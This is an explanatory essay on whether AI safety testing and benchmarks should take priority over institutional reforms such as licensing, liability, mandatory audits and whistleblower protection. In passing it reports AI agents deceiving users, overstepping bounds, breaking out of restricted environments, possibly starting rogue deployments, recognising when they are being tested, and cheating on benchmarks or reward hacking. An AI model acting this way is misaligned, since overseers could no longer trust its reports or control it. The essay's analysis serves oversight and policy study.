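# Whether measurable AI safety measures should come before institutional and incentive reform

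## What is being compared, and how testing came to the fore

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control. People who work on it disagree about what to do first. Some favour work that produces measurable results within months, such as testing AI models, publishing scores and comparing different companies' models. Others favour slower work on the laws, liabilities, outside checks and commercial rewards that shape how AI companies behave. Many people want both, but money, skilled staff and political attention are scarce, so someone has to choose which to prioritise.

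A shortage of evidence underlies the disagreement. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with expert advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Testing is a way to get the evidence sooner, whereas reform often means acting without it.

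Measurable AI safety measures produce output that can be counted or scored within months, such as evaluation suites, benchmarks and public test results. Institutional and incentive reform changes the rules, organizations, liabilities and rewards that affect AI companies.

### Evaluations and benchmarks

An evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is a narrower kind of eval, with a fixed set of test items and a score that lets anyone compare models on the same footing. One example is MirrorCode, made by the research group Epoch AI and by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced models. In MirrorCode, an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer with little supervision) must rebuild a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. According to METR's *Progress Report*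 (2026), current agents can finish rebuilds that would take a person weeks.

An evaluation can include more than benchmarks and support conclusions that no single score could. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight, and information from the companies about how they use agents internally. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

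MirrorCode measures capability, what a model can do. Other tests measure propensity, what a model tends to do, which calls for different precautions. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing for both. As a rule of thumb, it suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. To release such a model, a developer needs strong evidence about its propensities and strong controls against misuse.

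*PropensityBench* (2025) is a benchmark of the second sort. It gives models access to dangerous tools, puts them under pressure and records whether they use the tools. Propensity was largely unrelated to general capability, so more capable models were not reliably safer. Propensity is also harder to score. The usual logistic model for capability assumes that an AI's chance of success on an item rises with its ability relative to the item's difficulty, so more ability is always better. This doesn't suit a trait such as risk aversion, because an agent can be too cautious as well as too rash. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore gives each test item a lower and an upper limit, and estimates a model's level of the trait from its responses to many items.

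METR put little weight on propensity benchmarks in its risk report. It relied more on incidents, including cases where agents broke out of restricted environments or lied to users. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to finish the work or appear to have finished it. A known problem with any artificial test is evaluation awareness, where a model detects that it is being tested, which can change its behavior.

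### Four kinds of reform

Licensing would require companies to get official permission before training or releasing certain models. Shevlane and colleagues sketch a version in which an outside auditor or a regulator might have to approve a risky training run. The main effect is to shift the burden of proof to the company. It would have to persuade whoever grants the licence that its model is safe enough, whereas without a licence requirement it may release the model unless others can show that it is dangerous.

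Liability makes a company pay for harm after the event, which gives it a reason to take care beforehand. No official has to approve anything in advance, but courts need some standard of reasonable care, and for advanced AI that standard is unsettled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a court may later find a business negligent for adopting AI today. Some insurers exclude AI harms altogether. The European Commission tried to settle part of the law with an AI liability directive but withdrew it in the first half of 2025, as *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) records.

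A mandatory independent audit would require companies to give outside experts access to internal information. Brundage and colleagues expect an auditor to do more than evaluate the model. The auditor also verifies the company's own safety and security claims, examines the organisation, and has deep access to non-public information. They grade audits on four levels of assurance, from one where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides to one where the auditor can rule out material deception. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. At present, companies grant inside access through one-off contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A legal duty could remove much of that discretion. Brundage and colleagues, however, look largely to insurance and government purchasing to make audits more common.

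The fourth example is protection for whistleblowers, people inside an organisation who disclose illegal or unethical conduct to the authorities, the public or others in the organisation. Protection bars the employer from punishing them for it. This is particularly useful in AI, where companies keep a good deal secret for commercial reasons. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a release date, and staff may be the only people able to see this.

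### Cost, time, success and consent

A third-party evaluator, a body outside the AI company that tests its models, can start on a modest budget. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 to a new London evaluator, and its *Apollo Research — General Support* records a further $2,178,700. Larger operations cost far more. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Reform has no comparable price. Drafting a bill is cheap, but campaigning for it, staffing a regulator and complying with the law are not, and different people pay these costs.

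Testing is usually quicker than institutional reform. In early 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. The UK government, by contrast, was still delaying its AI legislation in mid-2025. Reform is not always slower, since Kraus also counts 18 new AI laws in California, and a trustworthy benchmark can take a long time to build.

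Success seems easier to see in testing than in reform, because a test produces a score. A model that completes a dangerous task can do at least that much, but Barnett and Thiergart stress in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that a failed attempt does not show that the model lacks the capability. A measure also tends to stop being a good one once people use it as a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Anyone can see whether a reform has become law, but judging whether it prevented harm requires a comparison with what companies would otherwise have done, which nobody observes directly.

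Testing and reform may differ most in whose consent they need. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists thirteen entries from March 2023 to November 2025 and marks ten as partnerships with the developer. The other three, which had no company involvement, concern the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. So an outsider can test what is public, but needs the company's agreement for early or deeper access. Reform can bind a company that objects, but it needs the consent of a legislature, and companies can lobby legislators.

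The two kinds of work overlap in several places. A law can require a test. *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) proposed safety standards under which developers would assess a model's dangerous capabilities and how controllable it is. Such a requirement is institutional reform, but the tests used to meet it are measurable safety measures. A rating can also cover a company's governance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on indicators such as whether they publish their safety evaluations and whether they pay outsiders to report flaws in their AI systems. This scoring is measurement, even though it measures institutional conduct, and it becomes reform only if a bad score has consequences for the company.

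If-then commitments, in which a company promises to take a stated precaution if a test shows a stated capability, are harder to classify because they combine a measurement with a rule. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes in companies' safety frameworks, has separate categories for what result counts as crossing a threshold and what the company must then do. The required action is a rule, though the company wrote it for itself and can usually rewrite it.

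### How testing became prominent

Tests of AI models were common before 2023, but they mostly measured traits such as bias, truthfulness and toxic language. In March 2023 ARC Evals, a team within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, published an evaluation of GPT-4 and Claude, the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic. In May Shevlane and colleagues, including staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argued for a new class of tests aimed at extreme risks. They presented evaluation as governance infrastructure, with results to be used in decisions about training, release and security, and in reports to outsiders.

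That same month Apollo Research (2023) announced itself as a specialist in detecting deception by AI models. It planned to be a third-party auditor for the leading companies and to advise on auditing regulations. ARC Evals announced in September that it would leave its parent organisation, and in December it took the name METR. It was more guarded about its role than Apollo, and its founder, Barnes, later wrote that METR had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability".

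Governments acted at about the same time. According to the OECD, the UK set up a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. In November the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Apollo showed some of its tests. UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute* reported that governments at the summit agreed to co-operate on safety testing. The taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute, the first state-backed body of its kind.

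The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave two reasons for public testing. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, where outsiders could not verify the results, and only governments had the secret knowledge that some national security tests require. The paper also said that the institute was "not a regulator", would not label any system safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. Companies would share information with it voluntarily.

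Testing grew quickly within those limits. By February 2024, what is now called the AI Security Institute had begun testing models before their release. By the Seoul summit that May, it had more than 30 technical researchers and had made its testing platform, Inspect, freely available, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The United States launched its own institute in November 2023, and Japan, Canada and South Korea announced plans for theirs. An international network of nine countries and the European Union followed in November 2024.

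Testing continued after the political mood that had produced it changed. In February 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". The American institute later dropped the word too, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network also dropped it and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the network's new focus as the science of evaluation. A plausible reason that testing lasted, which Leicht gives in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, is that evaluations appear scientifically neutral, most political groups can accept them, and they place little burden on industry as long as the requirements stay light.

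### Three claims, and two kinds of crowding out

People who argue for testing often conflate three claims. The weakest is only that measurable work is worth doing, meaning that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Barnett and Thiergart accept this claim but deny that evaluations should be the main way to make AI safe.

A stronger claim is that measurable work should get the next grant, the next hire or the next hour of a minister's time. This is a comparison at the margin, and the answer can change as more work is done in a field. Funding a first evaluator in 2023 may have been an excellent use of $1.5 million, even if funding a twentieth would be a poor use of it now.

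The claim about sequencing is that measurable work should happen before reform so that reform can be based on it. The UK government took roughly this position in 2023, when it called a better understanding of AI's capabilities and risks the first step, which would then inform regulation. Proponents of the claim have to show that reform depends on test results, or at least goes much better with them.

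None of these settles the others. A legislator could think testing is already well funded and want the next pound spent on enforcement lawyers, yet still believe that a licensing law must wait for reliable tests. A funder could give the next grant to testing because too few people work on it, and campaign for liability law in the same year.

Opponents of putting testing first often say that it causes resource crowding out, meaning that it takes money, staff or attention away from reform. Growth among evaluators doesn't demonstrate this, since testing may have attracted donors and engineers who would never have worked on legislation. The evidence would have to show where the resources would otherwise have gone. For example, it could show that a funder cut its reform grants to pay for tests, or that policy staff moved to evaluators and their old posts stayed empty. Leicht notes that many prominent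 evaluators share funders with policy organisations that promote evaluations. This establishes a common pool of money but doesn't show that either side lost by it, and some of the money went to people arguing for rules.

Support crowding out happens when seeing voluntary or partial measures makes people demand binding rules less. It could happen even if testing took nothing from anyone's budget. A related charge is safetywashing, which means presenting general capability gains or token measures as progress on safety. Leicht describes one way support might erode. Each time a company releases a model after a worrying test result and nothing happens, the public and officials get used to not reacting, and opponents of regulation can cite the episode the next time evaluators raise an alarm.

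To test this, a researcher would need to compare similar people, or similar legislatures, some aware of the voluntary measure and some not. A survey experiment could do this, as could records of lawmakers who cited company testing as their reason for not acting. A decline in enthusiasm for regulation would prove little on its own. Kraus attributes the retreat of 2025 to the Trump administration, competition with China, industry lobbying and AI's commercial success, all of which could have produced it even if evaluations had played no part. Evaluations could also have the opposite effect, since Barnett and Thiergart expect that alarming test results can build support for safety requirements.

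## The case for putting measurable measures first

People who would start with measurement usually accept that laws matter, but they think laws and incentives will stay weak until someone builds the tools to see what AI systems do. Jacob Steinhardt argues this at length in *Building technology to drive AI governance*. He is a professor of statistics and computer science at UC Berkeley and the chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds technology for understanding advanced AI (*Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile by the research programme MATS). He has a stake in the conclusion because Transluce makes some of the tools he recommends.

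Steinhardt addresses technically skilled people who want to improve AI governance, meaning the constraints, incentives and oversight that act on AI developers. They can do safety research inside a company, but its leaders, who face commercial pressure and are racing rivals, decide how much that research counts. They can also move into policy, but there they give up their technical advantage and compete with people experienced in policy. Steinhardt recommends building technology that changes what outsiders can know about AI, what companies gain by behaving well and what regulators can require. He calls this the most useful thing such a person can do at present. His claim is about how engineers should spend their time now, so it could be true even if lawyers should already be drafting statutes.

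### Two mechanisms and five roles

Steinhardt draws his evidence from climate policy, food safety and the COVID-19 pandemic. In each case, he finds that technology changed governance by measuring problems, so that people could see them and trace them to those responsible, and by lowering costs enough to make good behaviour affordable.

Measurement can guide strategy by showing how large a problem is and how fast it is growing. The Keeling curve, a long record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, did this for climate policy. For AI, Steinhardt points to METR's time horizons, which measure a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete alone would take a human. He also cites Epoch AI's figures on the growth of computing power used in training, which help legislators estimate when models will cross a legal threshold. Choosing what to track is harder for AI than for the climate because scientists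 understood how carbon dioxide causes warming, while nobody has an equally clear account of how any one measured property of AI leads to harm.

Measurement can also shift incentives. Fuel efficiency became a selling point for cars once there were standard official ratings, and AI companies already advertise their rankings on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of models. Steinhardt thinks public scores for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the reinforcement of delusions could similarly make companies compete on how their models behave.

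Some rules can't be enforced without measurement. A government can't run a market in emission permits unless someone measures the emissions. Food inspectors found it much easier to trace outbreaks once laboratories routinely sequenced the genes of foodborne bacteria. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, creates similar expectations. But developers still largely decide how to measure their own systems, so regulators struggle to compare results between companies.

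Falling costs can change the behaviour people settle into when each follows their own interest. Wind and solar power became cheaper as manufacturers made more of the equipment, a pattern known as Wright's law, until clean power could compete without a political fight. The equivalent for AI would be thorough testing that is cheap enough for developers and their customers to pay for routinely. METR often spends person-months on a single evaluation suite, because people must attempt the tasks for comparison and then read the runs to learn why an agent failed.

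Technology can also remove a trade-off, as electric cars did for people choosing between convenient transport and lower emissions. An auditor may want to examine a model's weights or training data, which the company wants to keep secret. Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of computer hardware, could let the auditor analyze the model without being able to copy its weights. Cryptographic proofs could let the company demonstrate a fact about its training without revealing its methods.

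Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that about ten well-chosen questions could stand in for the whole of several safety benchmarks, which cut the cost of running these established tests by 97–99%. They analysed the results of 192 language models on eight benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the properties of each question, such as its difficulty, from the pattern of answers. A tester can use these estimates to choose each new question based on the answers so far.

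However, testing new, more capable models has become harder. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that evaluators faced soaring computing costs and that some were getting far less time to study models before release. Steinhardt's falling cost curve may therefore apply much more to existing tests than to the search for dangers that nobody has yet measured.

### Methane leaks seen from space

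Methane, the main component of natural gas, causes around a third of today's global warming. Oil and gas operations leaked huge amounts of it until infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space. According to Steinhardt, operators now repair major leaks within days of detection, and being able to see leaks led the European Union to require satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels.

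UN figures support only part of this account. In 2023 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) launched a system that looks for large methane plumes in satellite data and alerts the government and the operator. After more than 1,200 notifications, UNEP's *Invisible but not unseen* put the response rate at 1%. A reply counted as a response if it gave UNEP information about the plume, even if nobody had fixed the leak. The rate had risen to 12% by October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings* (2025). By July 2026 it was 13%, and more than 5,000 alerts had helped bring about just over 40 verified repairs, according to *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) from the Emirati news agency WAM. One site can produce many plumes, so the share of leaking sites repaired is probably higher than those totals imply, but operators still fix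 leaks within days far less often than satellites find them that quickly.

The repairs that did happen had a large climate benefit. By November 2026, UNEP had counted 46 methane sources dealt with across 13 countries, equivalent to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year, according to Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026). Nine countries were responding to every major alert. But the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that energy-sector methane emissions stayed near record highs in 2025, according to Deccan Herald's *Methane emissions from fossil fuels remain very high* (2026).

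That result is discouraging because methane should be an easy case. Companies can sell the gas they capture, and the cleanest oil and gas producers are more than 100 times cleaner than the dirtiest, so the techniques for cutting emissions clearly exist. An AI company that delays a release to fix a fault has nothing comparable to sell.

Political decisions led to funding for part of the measurement. In the Global Methane Pledge of 2021, two years before the alert system started, governments promised to cut methane emissions by 30% by 2030, and the system belongs to a UN agency. The measurement also influenced policy, because governments can more easily regulate a leak that they can trace to a particular operator.

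But better detection has not protected methane rules. *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug* (Colman, Weise and Schonhardt, 2026) reported that President Trump announced the end of the previous administration's methane regulations at a rally in Texas, days after a satellite had found a large plume nearby. The EU was preparing to delay rules meant to favour energy imports with lower emissions. American and European regulators objected to the effect on energy prices and supply, and more accurate satellites do not address that objection.

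Someone must also have the authority and money to act on an alert. After the measurement was in place, the IEA addressed this institutional need with a framework for governments, *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, which each country can adapt to its own laws, operations and finances.

### Fuel economy on a test rig

A chassis dynamometer is a set of rollers on which a car can drive in place. The rollers resist the wheels as a road would while the driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds, so different laboratories can test the same car and get similar results. Steinhardt credits these rigs with making possible the US Corporate Average Fuel Economy standards, which set a minimum average fuel economy for the cars each manufacturer sells in a year.

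The order of events suggests that dynamometers made the fuel-economy rule enforceable but did not cause it. The US Environmental Protection Agency was already using them to test cars for pollution under the Clean Air Act of 1970, and it could calculate fuel use from the carbon in the exhaust. Then the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74 made petrol scarce and expensive. In December 1975 Congress passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, which required new cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon by the 1985 model year. The law also required the agency to use its test procedures for 1975 models, or others that gave comparable results.

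So the rigs had been funded because of a decision about air pollution, and an oil crisis created the demand for the standard. The test still mattered a good deal, because it let Congress write into law a number that officials could check, without waiting years for a procedure or relying on manufacturers' own figures. Of the two precedents, this one supports Steinhardt better, though it required a public agency with the legal power to make every manufacturer submit to the same test.

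The later history is a weaker argument for measurement. Cars used more fuel on the road than on the test rollers. Starting with the 1985 models, the agency lowered the fuel economy figures on window stickers to allow for this, but it kept judging compliance by the old procedure. Volkswagen later programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it, which US regulators made public in 2015. AI evaluators face a similar problem, called evaluation awareness, except that a model can learn to recognise a test without anyone programming it to.

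### Consent and feedback

One advantage of measurement, even where no law follows from it, is that it needs little political consent. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly released models and published the results. OpenAI called the exercise the first of its kind, and it required no vote by a legislature. Critics suspect that companies welcome evaluations as a way to avoid rules, but a year of voluntary testing at least produces information about models, which a year of deadlock over a bill may not.

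Tests also give funders and researchers feedback on every new model, while a donor to a political campaign may wait years for a result. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. It classed 22 of them, including six of the eleven on sycophancy and deception, as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Three effects had grown stronger, including models' tendency to prefer their own output when acting as judges.

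A funder could use results like these to move money from work on a fading problem to work on a growing one. But the results don't show that measuring the problems made them fade. Developers may have fixed some because of a published score, while others may have disappeared because newer models are more capable.

Fast feedback is more useful when the technology changes quickly. Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, said in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that recent incidents with AI agents had made the work feel more urgent. He said they had also made him more willing to put off longer-term scientific questions and look for practical measurements and remedies.

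### Working on a measured failure

Once engineers can measure a failure, they can test whether their attempts to reduce it work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied how much of this work AI agents could do. They chose ten failures that already had public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and susceptibility to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature and proposed training methods. The agents tried each method on a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

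Chen and colleagues designed the scoring to make cheap gains difficult. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

An agent had to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. The evaluator also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Each failure also had one more benchmark, which was hidden from the agents.

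On all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score. When agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, as expected from Goodhart's law. This is a reason to fund several different tests of the same failure.

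The agents also outperformed human researchers, though the comparison was somewhat uneven. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have done well by luck.

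An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. This makes a good benchmark more valuable, because it lets agents do useful safety work cheaply. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for methods, and people should refine the most promising ones. Agents need monitoring, since they cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

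A smaller trial was closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

All of this depends on having a score to improve, and many questions in safety research have none. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Over 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. The researchers also found the task hard, agreeing with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed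 the proposals in pairs. The 77% estimate includes only confident judgments and pairs with clearly different ratings.

If agents make fast progress on failures that benchmarks score and slow progress on the rest, a company could have excellent benchmark results and serious problems that no benchmark covers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse possibility, in which automated research on tasks that people can't easily check looks convincing but contains errors that neither humans nor agents notice, and developers wrongly believe they have made a model safe. Supporters of measurement can reply that this is a reason to build tests for more kinds of failure, but that works only for failures that somebody has thought of and knows how to score.

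### Public scores as competitive pressure

Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 to try to shift incentives through measurement. The tracker publishes results on 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

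Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. Neither the company's announcement nor iAfrica's report mentions a response from any developer with a poor score. The tracker was less than a week old in early December, hardly enough time to retrain a model, so its effect on companies is still unknown.

There is some reason to trust the scores. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control, although it also sells private evaluations to AI companies. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with the chipmaker Nvidia, but still ranked an Nvidia model as the most vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. Attackers compromised that model 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Two Google models did best on the same test, at 2.3% and 2.5%. A company can rank near the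 top of one table and at the bottom of another, and can choose which to advertise.

The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, which IT Brew covered in October, gave broadly similar results at the extremes. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an 11% chance of cheating, and Grok did worst of the models mentioned, at 78%. A company has more trouble dismissing a bad result when two organisations reach it separately.

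A good score may still mislead buyers. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. OpenAI also reported that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor.

Competitive pressure is also weaker when the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Kolter gives the example of a business that wants to run an open-weight model itself and needs to know that it behaves well by default. That business has a strong reason to avoid a model that attackers can hijack. It has much less reason to care whether a stranger could use the same model to help make a biological weapon, since other people would bear most of the harm. Public scores should therefore do most to reduce failures that hurt the buyer. The incentive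 to prevent other failures has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from regulation or liability.

### Whether tools are the bottleneck

Steinhardt's case depends on the claim that a lack of tools holds back AI governance more than a lack of political will. He says voters and policymakers want regulation but lack the infrastructure to measure AI, cheap evaluation tools and well-specified policy options. If he is right, another engineer will do more for regulation than another campaigner, and the tools should be ready before a political opportunity arises.

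His own methane example is the best objection. UNEP sends out its alerts for free, the satellites can locate a leak within days, and stopping it can save gas worth selling. Even so, 87% of alerts went unanswered in July 2026, and the United States and the EU were both retreating from rules they had already made. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, said that with this capability inaction "is not an oversight – it is a choice". Better tools mostly just record the harm more accurately when governments are unwilling to act.

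AI evaluators may depend on political will even more than methane researchers do. A satellite can observe a gas field without the operator's permission, whereas testing an unreleased model requires the company's consent or a law. Writing well-specified policy options, one of the items Steinhardt lists as missing, is as much a job for lawyers and officials as for engineers.

Even if the objection is right, a narrower version of the claim holds. Tools increase what a willing government can do, so they are most useful where the will to act already exists. The response rate to methane alerts rose from 1% to 13% in about two years, and no government could have answered such alerts before the satellites existed. In 1975 a working test let Congress act quickly once it wanted to. An EU regulator with legal powers over AI developers but no standard test to hold them to could use a better evaluation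 immediately, while a legislature that has no intention of passing a law would gain much less from one.

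## The case for putting institutions and incentives first

People who would start with reform think cases like methane show instead that a measurement changes little until someone has to act on it.

Gabriel Alfour takes this position further than most. He co-founded the AI safety start-up Conjecture in 2022 and advises ControlAI, an AI policy nonprofit, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. He fears that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction. He thinks evaluations do harm, should get no more funding and perhaps should stop altogether. Like Steinhardt, he has a stake in his conclusion, since he recommends that donors fund ControlAI.

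### Tests that nobody has to act on

Alfour begins with the theory of change published by Apollo Research, an evaluator, which explains how its work is meant to reduce risk. It assumes that regulations will require independent audits, as well as action when an audit finds something worrying. Alfour argues that no such regulations exist. If so, a company may release a model even if it does badly on a test, and he knows of no release that an outside evaluation has blocked or postponed. He concludes that testing achieves little until legislators pass the laws it relies on, so people who want testing to matter should work on those laws.

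Several people who replied to Alfour disputed his claim about regulation. The EU and some American states have passed AI laws, and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for outside evaluation of the most serious risks. This corrects Alfour but doesn't fully answer him, because a duty to test a model and publish the result is weaker than a duty to hold the model back. A company can meet the testing duty and still ignore what it learned.

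Other replies described a chicken-and-egg problem in which legislators find it hard to require something nobody yet knows how to do. They could create an agency with broad powers and let it work out the details, but that takes more political will, and the agency might make slow progress. If competent evaluators already exist, a law only has to make companies cooperate with them. This is a good reason to have some evaluators before the law passes, though it doesn't establish how many.

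Alfour's underlying premise has support from people who favor evaluations. *Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool* uses game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, to examine evaluation. It describes evaluation as one tool among several, including commitments, reputation, penalties and subsidies, and as much less useful alone. This supports building the missing tools, but it supports ending evaluation work only if that work hinders building them.

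### Who has to prove what

Alfour's next objection is that developers should bear the burden of proof. When experts seriously disagree about whether a research programme could kill everyone, Alfour thinks its developers should have to stop until they can show that it won't. In 2023 leading AI researchers and company heads signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety about the risk of extinction from AI, and experts disagree widely about how likely extinction is and when it might happen.

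Under outside testing, a system is presumed safe until someone shows that it is dangerous, though evaluators such as the AI Security Institute don't claim to prove a system safe. Alfour concludes that with evaluations, the public pays to look for evidence of danger, while companies never have to produce evidence of safety.

One critic replied that evaluators did not create this default. In common-law countries, people may generally do what no law forbids, so anyone who wants to regulate AI has to persuade legislators first. The critic pointed to American drug regulation, which tightened in stages. Early laws built up the government's power to regulate medicines. Then in 1962, after public outcry over a drug disaster, Congress required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe before selling it.

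This history supports both sides. The burden of proof shifted gradually, and officials had some capacity to judge the evidence before the decisive law passed. But shifting the burden required legislation, and it took a disaster to prompt that legislation. Anyone who expects the first AI disaster to leave no chance for reform afterward can't rely on a disaster to prompt new laws.

If no existing test can show that an advanced system is safe, requiring companies to prove safety amounts to a ban. Alfour, who wants a ban on superintelligence, accepts this consequence, but many others would not. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely would need another reason to apply such a strict rule.

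A more sympathetic reader added that even an accurate test result can do harm. An official who knows little about AI may relax on hearing that today's model cannot cause a particular catastrophe, and later wish that someone had warned more forcefully about the general danger.

### Access, staff and standing

Alfour also argues that evaluators cannot act as a check on AI companies because they depend too heavily on those companies for access to unreleased models. METR's chief executive has acknowledged that METR did some of its work under non-disclosure agreements, which left it without formal authority to alert anyone to a problem. Evaluators advertise companies as partners, and Alfour thinks these partnerships have become a measure of the evaluators' success. He adds that unnamed insiders told him they would lose access if they publicly criticised a company.

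Alfour also objects that people move between AI companies and the organisations that audit them. Senior figures at METR and the AI Security Institute used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He worries that they share the companies' assumptions, and that auditors will hesitate to criticise friends or possible future employers.

Some strongly disagreed with the point about staff. One critic observed that American financial regulators also recruit from Wall Street, because few other people understand the markets well enough. AI expertise is scarce too, and the critic would rather judge evaluators by their decisions than by their past employers. Alfour answered that outsiders rarely see those decisions in full, so signs of structural bias still count as evidence.

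Access is the more serious problem, and a law could fix it. An evaluator with a legal right to examine a model would not have to stay on good terms with the developer. Staffing is harder to fix, because the agencies that reformers want to create would have to hire from the same small pool as today's evaluators.

Dependence on companies has not silenced evaluators completely. METR needed four developers' cooperation for its 2026 risk report and still published its warning about rogue deployments. But outsiders can't tell how many findings evaluators have withheld.

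### Going straight to lawmakers

Alfour recommends telling politicians about the danger directly instead of testing. His February 2026 essay, *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*, describes ControlAI's campaign in the UK. In little more than a year, the group briefed over 150 lawmakers, and 112 of them supported its call for binding regulation. He credits the campaign with two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. He found persuasion the easiest part, because most lawmakers had never heard of the problem and cared about it once they had.

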